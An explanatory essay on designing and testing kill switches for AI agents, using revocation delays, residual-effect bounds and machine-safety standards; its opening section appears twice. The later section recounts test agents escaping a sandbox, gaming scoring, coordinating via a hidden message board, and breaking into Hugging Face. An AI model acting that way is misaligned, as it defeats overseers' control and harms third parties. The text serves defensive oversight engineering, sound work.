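# Kill switches for AI agents: removing authority faster than new effects arise, and testing that they do

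## What has to stop when an AI agent is switched off

A kill switch stops a machine in an emergency, when the ordinary way of shutting it down is too slow or has failed. Factory machines, escalators and petrol pumps have them. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's text can trigger actions such as sending a message, changing a record or moving money. A kill switch for an agent takes away its power to act, and is useful only if it does so before the agent causes further effects.

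In July 2026 two members of the US House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means of halting them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that the task is to build one reliable off-switch. He argues that it is harder to decide who may stop what, on what evidence, and who is responsible if a stop fails. Engineers face a similar difficulty, because switching off an agent can end several quite different things.

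### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only writes text. A second program, the harness, turns the text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues design decisions, drawn largely from building one harness, and describes the cycle a harness runs. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tools requested in the reply, and feeds the results into the next request. The cycle ends when the work is done or when it reaches a limit, which is about 100 rounds in Joshi's own harness.

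An online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. The agent has three tools: one sends e-mail through the shop's mail provider, one issues refunds through a payment company, and one starts helper agents (sub-agents), each of which runs its own loop on part of the work. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness sends the model the complaint, the shop's instructions and a list of the tools. The model's reply contains a line, in a fixed format, that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount, 40 euros. No money has moved yet. The harness checks that its rules allow the call, then contacts the payment company and presents the shop's credential, a secret key that proves the request comes from the shop. The payment company moves the 40 euros. The harness reports the success to the model, whose next reply contains a call to e-mail the customer, and the cycle repeats.

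The model never contacts the payment company directly. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". This makes an agent easier to stop, because a payment can be refused in at least two places, the harness and the payment company, regardless of what the model writes.

Moving the money is an effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own process. A refund that exists only as a line in the model's reply is not yet an effect. Every effect has a commit point, after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw it without someone else's help. Suppose the shop's refunds commit when the payment company accepts the request, and its e-mails commit when the mail provider hands the message on. A real shop would have to ask both companies when the commit point occurs.

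Authority is everything that lets the agent cause effects. For the shop's agent, it consists of the payment key, the login for the mail provider, the network connection to both, the running processes, and the right to start helpers. The shop's written instructions are not part of this authority. An instruction such as "refund only damaged goods" may influence what the model writes, but the payment company never sees it and will honour any request that carries a valid key. A stop order is the instruction to reduce the agent's authority. It can come from a person or from an automatic rule, such as one that triggers when refunds exceed a set sum per hour.

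### Four meanings of shutting down

One morning the agent starts refunding orders that do not qualify. By ten o'clock the payment company has paid 40 of these refunds, and the agent has handed a list of 60 more to a helper on another server. A supervisor notices and gives the order to "shut it down", which could now mean any of four things.

| What the shop does | The agent's next reply | The helper's 60 refunds | The 40 refunds already paid |
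|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the model's output | Never arrives | Continue | Stay paid |
| Kills the agent's process | Never arrives | Continue | Stay paid |
| Removes the authority | May arrive, but its tool calls fail | Fail, if the helper's access goes too | Stay paid |
| Undoes the effects | Unaffected | Unaffected | Return in part, with other people's help |

Most stop buttons in chat software appear to end the model's output, but whether anything else ends depends on the harness. Joshi tested this on his own program, Crewroom, by interrupting it during a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in all three runs. This is one harness, tested by its builder, and careful programming can remove the fault. Still, the test shows that a stop message on the screen is poor evidence that an action has stopped.

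Killing the process goes further because it ends the program that carries out the model's requests. In Joshi's harness, when the engine that runs the loop died, the command died with it, again in three runs out of three. In other harnesses he found tool processes that survived a crash and completed their work later. A harness can also pass a stop on to the helpers it has started, and Joshi's tests check for that. But it can stop only the helpers it has a record of and can control. The shop's helper runs on a different server, and it still has its list of orders and a valid key after the agent that started it dies. Such a leftover worker is called an orphan, and it has to be stopped separately. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) makes the same point about test runs of AI systems, where an agent may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched a program before anyone stops it.

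The shop can also remove the agent's authority by telling the payment company to refuse its key. Once the company does so, it doesn't matter whether the model is still writing, whether the process is still running, or how many helpers there are, as long as they all depend on that key. This resembles an old legal rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into agent systems, notes that at common law a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, ends an agency relationship by revocation.

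## What has to stop when an AI agent is switched off

A kill switch stops a machine in an emergency, when the ordinary way of shutting it down is too slow or has failed. Factory machines, escalators and petrol pumps have one. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, so that the model's text leads to actions such as sending a message, changing a record or moving money. A kill switch for an agent takes away its power to act, and is useful only if it does so before the agent produces further effects.

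In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that the act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means of halting them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the phrase "kill switch" makes the task sound like building one reliable off-switch. Perez considers it harder to decide who may stop what, on what evidence, and who is responsible for a stop that fails. The engineering is also difficult, because switching an agent off can end several quite different things.

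### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only writes text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, runs any tools called in the reply, and includes the results in the next request. The cycle repeats until the work is done or it reaches a limit, which is about 100 rounds in the harness Joshi built.

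An online shop, for example, might use an agent to handle complaints. The agent has three tools. One sends e-mail through the shop's mail provider, one issues refunds through a payment company, and one starts helper agents (sub-agents), each of which runs its own loop on part of the work. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness sends the model the complaint, the shop's instructions and a list of the tools. The model's reply includes a line in a fixed format that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount, 40 euros. No money has moved yet. The harness checks whether its rules allow the call, then contacts the payment company and presents the shop's credential, a secret key that proves the request comes from the shop. The payment company moves the 40 euros. The harness reports the success to the model, whose next reply requests an e-mail to the customer, and the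 cycle repeats.

The model never contacts the payment company directly. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Someone who wants to stop the agent can therefore have a payment refused in at least two places, the harness and the payment company, regardless of what the model writes.

The moved money is an effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own process. A refund that exists only as a line in the model's reply is not yet an effect. Every effect has a commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw it without someone else's help. Suppose the shop's refunds commit when the payment company accepts the request, and its e-mails commit when the mail provider hands the message on. A real shop would have to ask each company what the commit point is.

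Authority is everything that lets the agent cause effects. For the shop's agent, this means the payment key, the login for the mail provider, the network connections to the payment company and the mail provider, the running processes, and the right to start helpers. The shop's written instructions are not part of the agent's authority. An instruction such as "refund only damaged goods" may influence what the model writes, but the payment company never sees it and will honour any request that carries a valid key. A stop order is an instruction to reduce the agent's authority. It can come from a person or from an automatic rule, such as one that triggers when refunds exceed a set sum per hour.

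### Four meanings of shutting down

One morning the agent begins to refund orders that do not qualify. By ten o'clock the payment company has paid out 40 of these refunds, and the agent has sent a list of 60 more to a helper on another server. A supervisor notices and orders the agent shut down, which could mean any of four things.

| What the shop does | The agent's next reply | The helper's 60 refunds | The 40 refunds already paid |
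|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the model's output | Never arrives | Continue | Stay paid |
| Kills the agent's process | Never arrives | Continue | Stay paid |
| Removes the authority | May arrive, but its tool calls fail | Fail, if the helper's access goes too | Stay paid |
| Undoes the effects | Unaffected | Unaffected | Come back in part, with other people's help |

A stop button in a chat window visibly ends the model's output. Whether it ends anything else depends on the harness. Joshi interrupted the home-built harness during a command that took 30 seconds. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and finished its work, so a stop notice on the screen is poor evidence that an action has stopped. This was one harness, tested by its builder, and a harness can avoid the fault by killing the command along with everything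 the command has started.

Killing the process goes further because it ends the program that carries out the model's requests. In Joshi's harness, when the engine that runs the loop died, the command died with it, again in three runs out of three. In other harnesses, Joshi saw tool processes survive a crash and finish their work later. A harness can also pass a stop on to the helpers it has started, and Joshi's tests check for that. But the shop's helper runs on a different server with a list of orders and a valid key, and it keeps both when the agent that started it dies. A worker left running like this is called an orphan and must be stopped separately. Lu (2026) gives the same warning in *Safe AI Evaluation* about test runs of AI systems, where an agent may have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched a program before anyone stops it.

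Killing a process takes away one piece of the agent's authority, but the shop can also tell the payment company to refuse the agent's key. Once the company does so, it doesn't matter whether the model is still writing or how many helpers are running, as long as they all depend on that key. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into agent systems, points out that revocation is also how a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, ends an agency relationship at common law. In the proposed design, revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, down the whole chain of helpers. The paper also cites an observation that stopping an agent may require a separate intervention on each of its sub-agents. Whether one revocation is enough depends on how the helper got its key. If the key derives from the agent's, one revocation disables both,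 but if an employee gave the helper a key of its own to save time, the shop must remember to revoke that key too.

These measures only affect what the agent can do next, so they cannot reverse the 40 refunds, which passed their commit point before ten o'clock. Lu notes more generally that once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, shutdown cannot necessarily undo it. To recover the money, the shop has to take new actions, such as sending a request to the payment company or a letter to each customer, and some customers will have spent the money or will refuse to return it. E-mails are harder to repair, because the shop can send a correction but people who read the original will still know what it said. These repairs also need authority, so if the shop cuts off its own access to the payment company in the rush, its staff may be unable to correct the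 errors.

### The industrial emergency stop

Machine builders have worked on the same questions for decades. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and keeps an older directive's emergency-stop requirement, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A normal stop brings the machine safely to rest, then cuts the energy supply to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. An operational stop leaves the supply on, as long as something monitors and maintains the standstill. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". It must be available in every operating mode, and releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. It must also be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

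These rules require more than a red button. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a note on the older directive, describes the emergency stop as both the control that gives the stop command and the components that then halt the dangerous functions. A dashboard button that marks the shop's agent as "stopped" in a database is only the control. The shop also needs a component that makes the payment company and the mail provider refuse the agent's requests.

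IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, gives them in plain words:

- Category 0 stops the robot by removing power immediately.
- Category 1 stops it in an orderly, controlled manner and removes power once it is still.
- Category 2 stops it and keeps the drives powered.

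Cutting a machine's power immediately is not always the safest way to stop it. A motor without power cannot brake, and an arm without power may not hold what it carries. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, warns in its technical manual that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop a robot's arm on a worker, and the European regulation requires that a held piece not fall when power fails. Category 1 exists for such machines. The safety engineers Bumpus and O'Donovan count only two categories of emergency stop in EN ISO 13850, the standard for these devices. Category 2 is not one of them, which makes sense because it leaves the machine with the power to move. The shop faces a similar choice between cutting everything at once and letting half-finished work reach a safe point, and this choice is the reason for stopping agents in stages.

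### One machine, many owners

The comparison between AI agents and machines fails because they get their power differently. A factory robot has roughly one power supply, and whoever controls the supply controls the robot. OSHA's manual does note that robots may run on electrical, pneumatic or hydraulic power, and that springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can hold dangerous energy. But all of these are in one installation, whose designers could plan for them.

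The shop's agent draws its authority from several organisations. A model provider runs the model. The shop, or a cloud company it pays, runs the harness. The payment company and the mail provider each keep their own list of valid credentials, and the helper's server may belong to another firm. Each organisation can withdraw only what it controls. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's own head of IT should switch off AI inside the company's software, but each would be shutting off something different.

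In two events of 2026, companies stopped only the part of a system that they controlled. In June, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Withdrawing a model stops any agent built on it but does not cancel the payment keys that customers have given the agent. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it could not switch off the agents because it did not know who operated them. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

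Perez arranges stops in a series that begins with the escalator, which has one visible hazard and a button anyone may press. Next come the process plant, which must be shut down in sequence, and the railway, where stops work across a network. The series ends with agentic AI, where control is spread across many actors, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and a capable system may work around the attempt to halt it. The European machinery rules require designers of machines that work together to make the stop controls reach all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. That requirement depends on designers knowing the whole assembly. But nobody designed the shop, the payment company, the mail provider and the model provider as one assembly, and an agent that can start helpers or sign up for new services changes the assembly while it works.

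Authority also differs from power in that it continues without a steady supply. A motor needs current at every moment, so interrupting the current is enough to stop it. In an emergency-stop circuit, the button normally holds the circuit closed, so a broken wire stops the machine just as pressing the button does. A payment key stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, so if a revocation message is lost, the agent can still pay. Short-lived credentials, which one of IT Brew's interviewees recommends, reduce this problem because the agent loses access unless they are renewed. Without them, the shop has to reach every owner, and each will act at its own speed. The mail provider may refuse the agent within a second while the payment company keeps accepting its refunds for several minutes.

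## How to state the guarantee

A shop that can cut off its agent's e-mail in seconds and its refunds in ten minutes has a kill switch, but no test could refute the claim that it is "fast". To make the claim testable, the shop must state when it starts counting and the maximum time the cutoff will take.

### The timeline of a stop

Suppose the shop's bad morning went as follows, with one wrong refund every five seconds.

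| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:56:40 | The agent issues its first wrong refund |
| 9:59:00 | The supervisor notices (detection) |
| 9:59:50 | The supervisor decides to stop the agent |
| 10:00:00 | The supervisor gives the stop order |
| 10:00:02 | The mail provider begins to refuse the agent |
| 10:10:00 | The payment company begins to refuse the agent, and no refund can commit after this |

The revocation delay, the time from the stop order until a system refuses the agent, is 2 seconds at the mail provider and 600 seconds at the payment company. A system can still carry out the agent's earlier requests after it starts refusing new ones. For example, a mail provider that refuses new messages from 10:00:02 may still be delivering messages it accepted a second earlier.

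The 40 refunds paid before ten o'clock lie outside any promise about revocation. Residual effects are the ones that commit after the order, and the shop can promise three different things about them:

- No effect happens after the shop has confirmed the stop.
- At most N residual effects happen.
- No effect happens later than T seconds after the stop order.

Any one of these can hold while the other two fail, so a team that claims its agent "stops safely" has to say which it means.

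### What each promise leaves open

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), an audit of six agent frameworks, sets out four clauses on what a stop should mean. Under one of them, the run must have no further effects once the caller has observed the stop. Khan checks this at the commit point, so each test run gives a yes or no. But the clause sets no deadline for confirming the stop to the caller, so a switch that never confirms it cannot violate the clause, even if the agent keeps working for a week.

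A confirmation can also be wrong. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on software for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports a test with a task of twelve stages, each of which waits 200 milliseconds and then writes one record. The testers requested cancellation after three records. In half of the 24 runs, the task checked its cancellation status before every write. The system marked every task as cancelled, but the tasks in the other half, which never checked, wrote all twelve records. The total of 180 records across all runs implies that the tasks that did check stopped at three.

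*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes what a trustworthy confirmation of revocation would require. A central ledger retires the agent's grant of authority, after which nobody can issue new authority under it. Every system that can produce effects then installs its own fence, which rejects anything relying on the old grant. Each system gives a receipt for every action it accepted before its fence went up, and the protocol matches messages sent between systems against messages received, so that work still in transit is not missed. A checker then returns one of three verdicts: the old authority can cause no new effects, it still can, or the evidence is inconclusive, with a timeout never counted as success.

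In Zhu and Wang's own test suite, an already scheduled effect still occurred in three runs without fences, but the system rejected it in four runs with fences, including one after a restart. No real mail or payment company took part. The proof also depends on a list of every system that the agent's authority can reach. If a provider offers no way to query, fence or expire an action, the verdict stays unsettled permanently. The shop's payment company might well be such a provider.

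A promise of T seconds avoids the problem of late confirmation because T is counted from the order. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials for sub-agents that work only together with a recent signed signal, a heartbeat, from the parent agent. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats end, and no message has to reach the sub-agents. After that, a sub-agent can prove its identity for at most the sum of the age at which other systems stop accepting a heartbeat, the interval between heartbeats, and the clock error. Deochake gives a worst case of 40 seconds for a heartbeat every ten seconds. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the calculated limit.

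This result depends on clocks that agree within a known error and on a signing key that nobody can steal from the parent. It also limits only when an agent can log in, and the agent's last action may take effect later. A payment that a sub-agent requests in the 39th second may commit in the 45th. To promise T for effects, the shop has to add the longest time that an accepted action takes to commit.

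A time limit (T) doesn't cap the number of effects (N) either. In 40 seconds the shop's agent issues eight refunds at its usual rate, while a faster agent could issue thousands. When each effect does about the same harm, as with refunds, N is what matters. T matters more when staff are waiting to start repairs, because a single late write can corrupt a database they have just restored.

### Counting the effects that still land

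For a single channel, such as e-mail or refunds, the shop can calculate N from four quantities. Let q be the largest number of in-flight actions at the moment of the order, r the highest rate at which the channel admits new ones, R the revocation delay, and b the burst allowance. Many rate limiters let an idle client save up unused capacity and use it all at once, and b is the most it can save.

All the in-flight actions may commit, which gives q. Until the channel refuses the agent, it goes on admitting new actions, at most b in a burst and r × R at the steady rate. Nothing else gets in, so:

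residual effects ≤ q + b + r × R

The guarantee needs a separate term, q, for requests the agent has already submitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel these requests. Preventing their effects requires the cooperation of the service carrying them out.

With some plausible figures for the shop, the bound works out as follows.

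| Channel | q | b | r | R | Most residual effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 3 | 0 | 5 per second | 2 s | 3 + 0 + 10 = 13 |
| Refunds | 1 | 0 | 0.2 per second | 600 s | 1 + 0 + 120 = 121 |

The agent sends e-mail 25 times as often as it issues refunds, yet nine times as many refunds can get through, worth 4,840 euros at 40 euros each. This is because revocation takes 300 times as long for refunds as for e-mail, which outweighs their lower rate. An engineer who ranked the channels by traffic would start with e-mail, where even instant revocation would prevent only ten messages. Cutting the payment company's delay from ten minutes to one would prevent 108 refunds. For other channels, the ranking depends on the rate multiplied by the revocation delay, r × R.

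In the example the helper had only 60 orders on its list, so it would run out after five minutes. The shop cannot rely on that in its guarantee, because a misbehaving agent could have written a longer list. For the same reason, r and R must be limits that some component enforces, not averages from a normal week. Many systems check a stored copy of the revocation data to save time. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do to computer infrastructure, requires such systems to limit how long the copy stays valid. It also requires the component that executes actions to fail closed, which means refusing all high-consequence actions when it cannot get fresh revocation data. Without such rules, a broken connection can keep an old copy in use indefinitely, so R has no upper limit.

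*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives a bound closely related to this one and uses it to compare revocation methods. In one simulated case, a sales agent performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and loses its permission at the start.

| How the agent loses access | Limit on unauthorised operations | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The authority notifies it at once | Speed × network delay | 500 |
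| Its permission comes up for a check at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Its credential expires after 60 ticks | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Its credential expires after 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin reports that every result matches the formula exactly, but the match is weak evidence because the simulated agent acts at a constant speed, so the program merely repeats the multiplication. For the interval checks, the match also depends on entering a network delay of one tick, although the delay in the scenario is five.

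The credential that expires after 50 operations is more useful because its limit does not depend on speed. Once the agent has used up its allowance, it must request a new credential, and an authority that has revoked its permission will not issue one. If the shop's agent held a payment key good for ten refunds, and the shop stopped issuing keys at the moment of the order, at most 11 refunds could still go through, however slow the payment company was. Renewals add traffic. Parakhin calculates that 2% of operations require renewal with an allowance of 50, and 10% with an allowance of ten.

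An operation limit can lose its advantage when agents are slow. In a simulated bank with ten agents that acted only about half the time, the limit let through an average of 32 unauthorised operations, compared with 15 under immediate notification.

### Holding effects back

The shop can also delay effects. Suppose every effect waits D seconds in a queue that the agent does not control, and the shop can cancel whatever is waiting. The stop order comes at time 0, and the queue stops releasing effects R seconds later. An effect submitted at time s would commit at s + D, so it lands only if s + D is less than R. If D is greater than R, s must be negative, so only effects that the agent submitted before the order can land.

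A supervisor will usually want more than that, because the action that raised the alarm came before the order. If detection and decision together take A seconds, the agent submitted that action at time −A, and the action will commit at D − A. The order can cancel it in time only if D exceeds A + R.

In the example, 200 seconds passed between the first wrong refund and the order. If the shop could cancel refunds only through the payment company, which takes 600 seconds, it would have to hold every refund for more than 13 minutes. But the shop can run the queue itself and send each refund to the payment company only after the hold ends. R is then the time the shop needs to freeze its own queue, perhaps one second, so a five-minute hold leaves a wide margin. With that hold, all 40 refunds that went out before ten o'clock would still have been waiting.

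A hold of D seconds does not reduce the number of residual effects, but it changes which ones land. Until the freeze takes effect, the queue keeps releasing what the agent submitted D seconds earlier, at up to the usual rate. If D exceeds A + R, with A counted from the first bad action, every effect that still lands was submitted before that action.

The hold slows ordinary business, since every honest customer also waits five minutes, and an agent that needs the result of one action before it can choose the next will run very slowly. The rule also depends on complete mediation. If the agent can reach the payment company without going through the queue, the hold gives no protection there.

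### Agents that create further authority

The calculations so far take the number of agents as fixed. But an agent that can start helpers or issue credentials may add new holders of authority while the shop is still revoking the authority of the old ones.

Suppose each holder creates g new holders per second, and the shop revokes holders at a rate of v per second for each one in existence. With v = 0.5, a holder survives two seconds on average. The number of holders changes by (g − v) × n per second, so from a starting number n0 it follows

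n(t) = n0 · exp((g − v)t)

If each holder also causes e effects per second, adding these up from the order onwards gives a total of e · n0 / (v − g), provided that v is greater than g. Otherwise the total has no limit. With 100 holders at the start, e = 0.2 and v = 0.5:

| Creation rate g | Number of holders | Total residual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shrinks | 40 |
| 0.1 | Shrinks a little more slowly | 50 |
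| 0.4 | Shrinks slowly | 200 |
| 0.6 | Doubles about every 7 seconds | No limit |

In the last case there would be about 40,000 holders after a minute.

The shop should therefore remove the power to create authority before it revokes anything else. When g is 0.1, doing so prevents only ten of 50 effects. But nobody knows g in the middle of an incident, and when g is close to v, a small error in estimating it can be the difference between a few hundred effects and an unlimited number. Once g is zero, the estimate no longer matters. Zhu and Wang's protocol follows this order: the ledger stops issuing new authority before any system puts up its fence. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses agents that copy and replace themselves, and aims to conserve the population's total authority when they do. If a new helper receives a share of its parent's allowance instead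 of a full copy, adding holders no longer increases the number of effects.

The formula optimistically assumes that the shop can revoke faster as holders multiply. That may be true of an automatic system but not of an employee working through a list. If the shop can revoke only a fixed number per second, the number of holders falls only if that rate exceeds g × n0. With 100 holders and g = 0.1, the employee would have to revoke more than ten per second.

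### Testing the assumptions

These formulas are illustrative models, and none of the shop's figures comes from a real deployment. How well the results apply in practice depends on what happens when the assumptions fail.

The residual-effect bound depends less on constant rates than the growth formula does. If q, b, r and R are all true maximums, the bound holds even when the agent works unevenly. The growth formula gives an average, which at g = 0.1 is 50 effects per incident. A single incident may produce more if a few holders multiply before the shop reaches them, so the formula doesn't justify promising "at most 50".

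Independence fails more easily. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. Likewise, if the shop's rate limit applies to each helper separately, ten helpers could issue 1,210 refunds instead of 121, so the limit has to cover the shop's whole account. Retries can also add to the count, because a purchase that seemed to time out may have gone through, and repeating it buys a second item. One network failure may also delay revocation messages to several providers at once, so a shop should not treat several long delays on the same day as an unlikely coincidence.

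The models also leave out how the agent reacts to being stopped. Lu warns that stopping an agent could trigger further activity. An agent whose e-mails start to fail may retry them or switch to a channel that is still open, without intending to resist. An enforced limit on r covers the extra speed but not the choice of actions. Parakhin concedes that a compromised agent could use its last permitted operations for the most damaging actions available, and leaves this as an open problem. For the shop, 121 refunds of 40 euros and 121 refunds of 4,000 euros satisfy the same bound. A limit on euros per hour would also bound the amount refunded. Such limits do not remove information the agent has already read, which it can pass on through any channel that still works.

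### The safety distance of a machine

Machine builders use a formula of the same shape. A light curtain is a set of light beams in front of a dangerous machine, and when a hand breaks a beam, the machine stops. Because stopping takes time, the curtain must stand far enough away that the hand cannot arrive first. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), which is identical with the 2010 edition of the international standard ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance as

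S = K × T + C

K is the body's approach speed. T here is the whole stopping time, from the moment the hand breaks the beam until the machine can no longer hurt anyone, including the curtain's reaction time. C is the distance the hand can travel past the curtain before the curtain reacts. In one of the standard's worked examples, the curtain takes 30 milliseconds to react and the machine takes another 250 to stop, so T is 0.28 seconds. With K at 1,600 millimetres per second and C at 128 millimetres, the curtain must stand at least 576 millimetres from the danger zone.

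K × T plays the part of r × R, and C the part of q + b. The standard makes stopping time an input to the design: a slower brake obliges the builder to move the curtain back, and if there is no room, to change the machine or choose another safeguard. The shop can turn its own bound round in the same way, by fixing N and solving for the delay:

R ≤ (N − q − b) / r

If the shop can tolerate ten residual refunds, the payment company must refuse the agent within 45 seconds. If the company needs at least ten minutes, the shop has to slow the agent to one refund every 67 seconds or hold refunds in a queue.

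To establish T, the standard requires builders to take at least ten measurements, triggering the stop at the point in the machine's motion that gives the longest stopping time. They then use the highest value, or the mean plus three standard deviations if that is greater. They cannot use the mean alone unless something monitors the stopping time, because the machine would take longer than the mean in half of all cases. The standard excludes some cases from its method, such as machines with unpredictable stopping performance. The shop is in that position if its payment company will not commit to any limit on R.

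BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British publication of the standard's current edition, replaces the 2010 text. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where DDS accounts for how far a person can reach past or over the safeguard, and Z accounts for uncertainties such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The new edition adds a further distance for machines that move about, because the hazard keeps moving while it is stopping. An agent that can start helpers after the stop order is more like a moving machine than a fixed press.

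The comparison is weakest for K, the approach speed. The standard bases K on data about human bodies, using 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching arm, and does not cover running, jumping or falling. No similar data determine an agent's speed, so the shop has to impose r itself before it can calculate anything.

### A switch slower than the harm

*The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, says that a feature has no kill switch if stopping it takes longer than its "blast time", the time it needs to do its damage. The minimum harm from an incident is the rate of harm multiplied by the delay. An agent that calls a paid service 50 times a second at five cents a call costs $2.50 per second, so a one-minute delay costs $150, excluding other damage. The post opens with a switch that took 43 minutes to work while the agent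 made 8,000 calls to a billing system, but it names no company, so the story is best read as an illustration.

The post is more useful on how such delays build up without anyone choosing them. An employee changes a setting on a dashboard, which takes about 0.2 seconds to register. Regional databases copy the change in one to three seconds. A cache may keep serving the old value for 30 to 60 seconds, and the application checks for a new value only once a minute. The total delay can reach about two minutes, although each default is sensible for ordinary settings. The post recommends measuring the whole path and then choosing, for each feature, the switch that uses the fewest resources while still acting faster than the harm.

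Blast time is hard to define for an agent like the shop's, because the harm begins with the first wrong refund. The argument works only once the shop has decided how much harm it can accept. If it can accept ten residual refunds, the blast time is the 45 seconds calculated above, and the practitioners' rule is equivalent to the residual-effect bound. The post also measures time from the decision to stop, which leaves out everything the agent did before. If the shop can survive 50 wrong refunds in total, and the agent has issued 40 by the time the shop gives the order to stop, the shop can accept only ten more.

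Some effects are unacceptable even once, such as the agent deleting the order database or sending the customer list to a stranger. For these, N is zero, so the shop would need a revocation delay of zero with nothing in flight, which no stop order can achieve. It has to refuse such actions in advance or hold them until someone has had time to review them.

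## Time lost before anyone orders a stop

At the shop, 200 seconds passed between the first wrong refund and the stop order, even though the supervisor was at work, knew which agent was issuing the refunds, and had the right to stop it. In general, someone has to notice a problem, find out which agent is causing it, decide that it justifies a stop, and reach a person entitled to order one. A faster kill switch doesn't shorten any of these stages. If they take five hours and revocation takes ten minutes, an instantaneous switch would cut the total time by about 3%.

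### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but could fetch software from an internal package server. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that had received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat the scoring. They exploited the package server to reach the internet and also used it as a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

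Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time an OpenAI team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
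| 4–5 July | Agent traffic overloads the package server. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to the agents |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
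| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

At OpenAI, most of the time went to deciding whether to stop. By 27 June, two weeks before Hugging Face lost any data, the staff on call had an alert and knew which test had caused it. They judged that the test could continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on them.

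On 5 July, the day it discovered the damage, OpenAI cut off the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They treated the problem as a faulty server and restarted the tests two days later. The agents soon found other flaws.

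The delay on 19 July was shorter, but in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped run, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. An earlier order to stop would have prevented much of this. At the shop's rate of one wrong refund every five seconds, the same delay would produce about 4,000 wrong refunds, compared with 120 during the payment company's ten-minute revocation.

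A better switch would have helped with the shutdown that followed. OpenAI took until 23 July to report that it had shut down the family of research models involved, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It is now building tools that halt tests by the type of work, agent or task.

#### Two companies with half the information each

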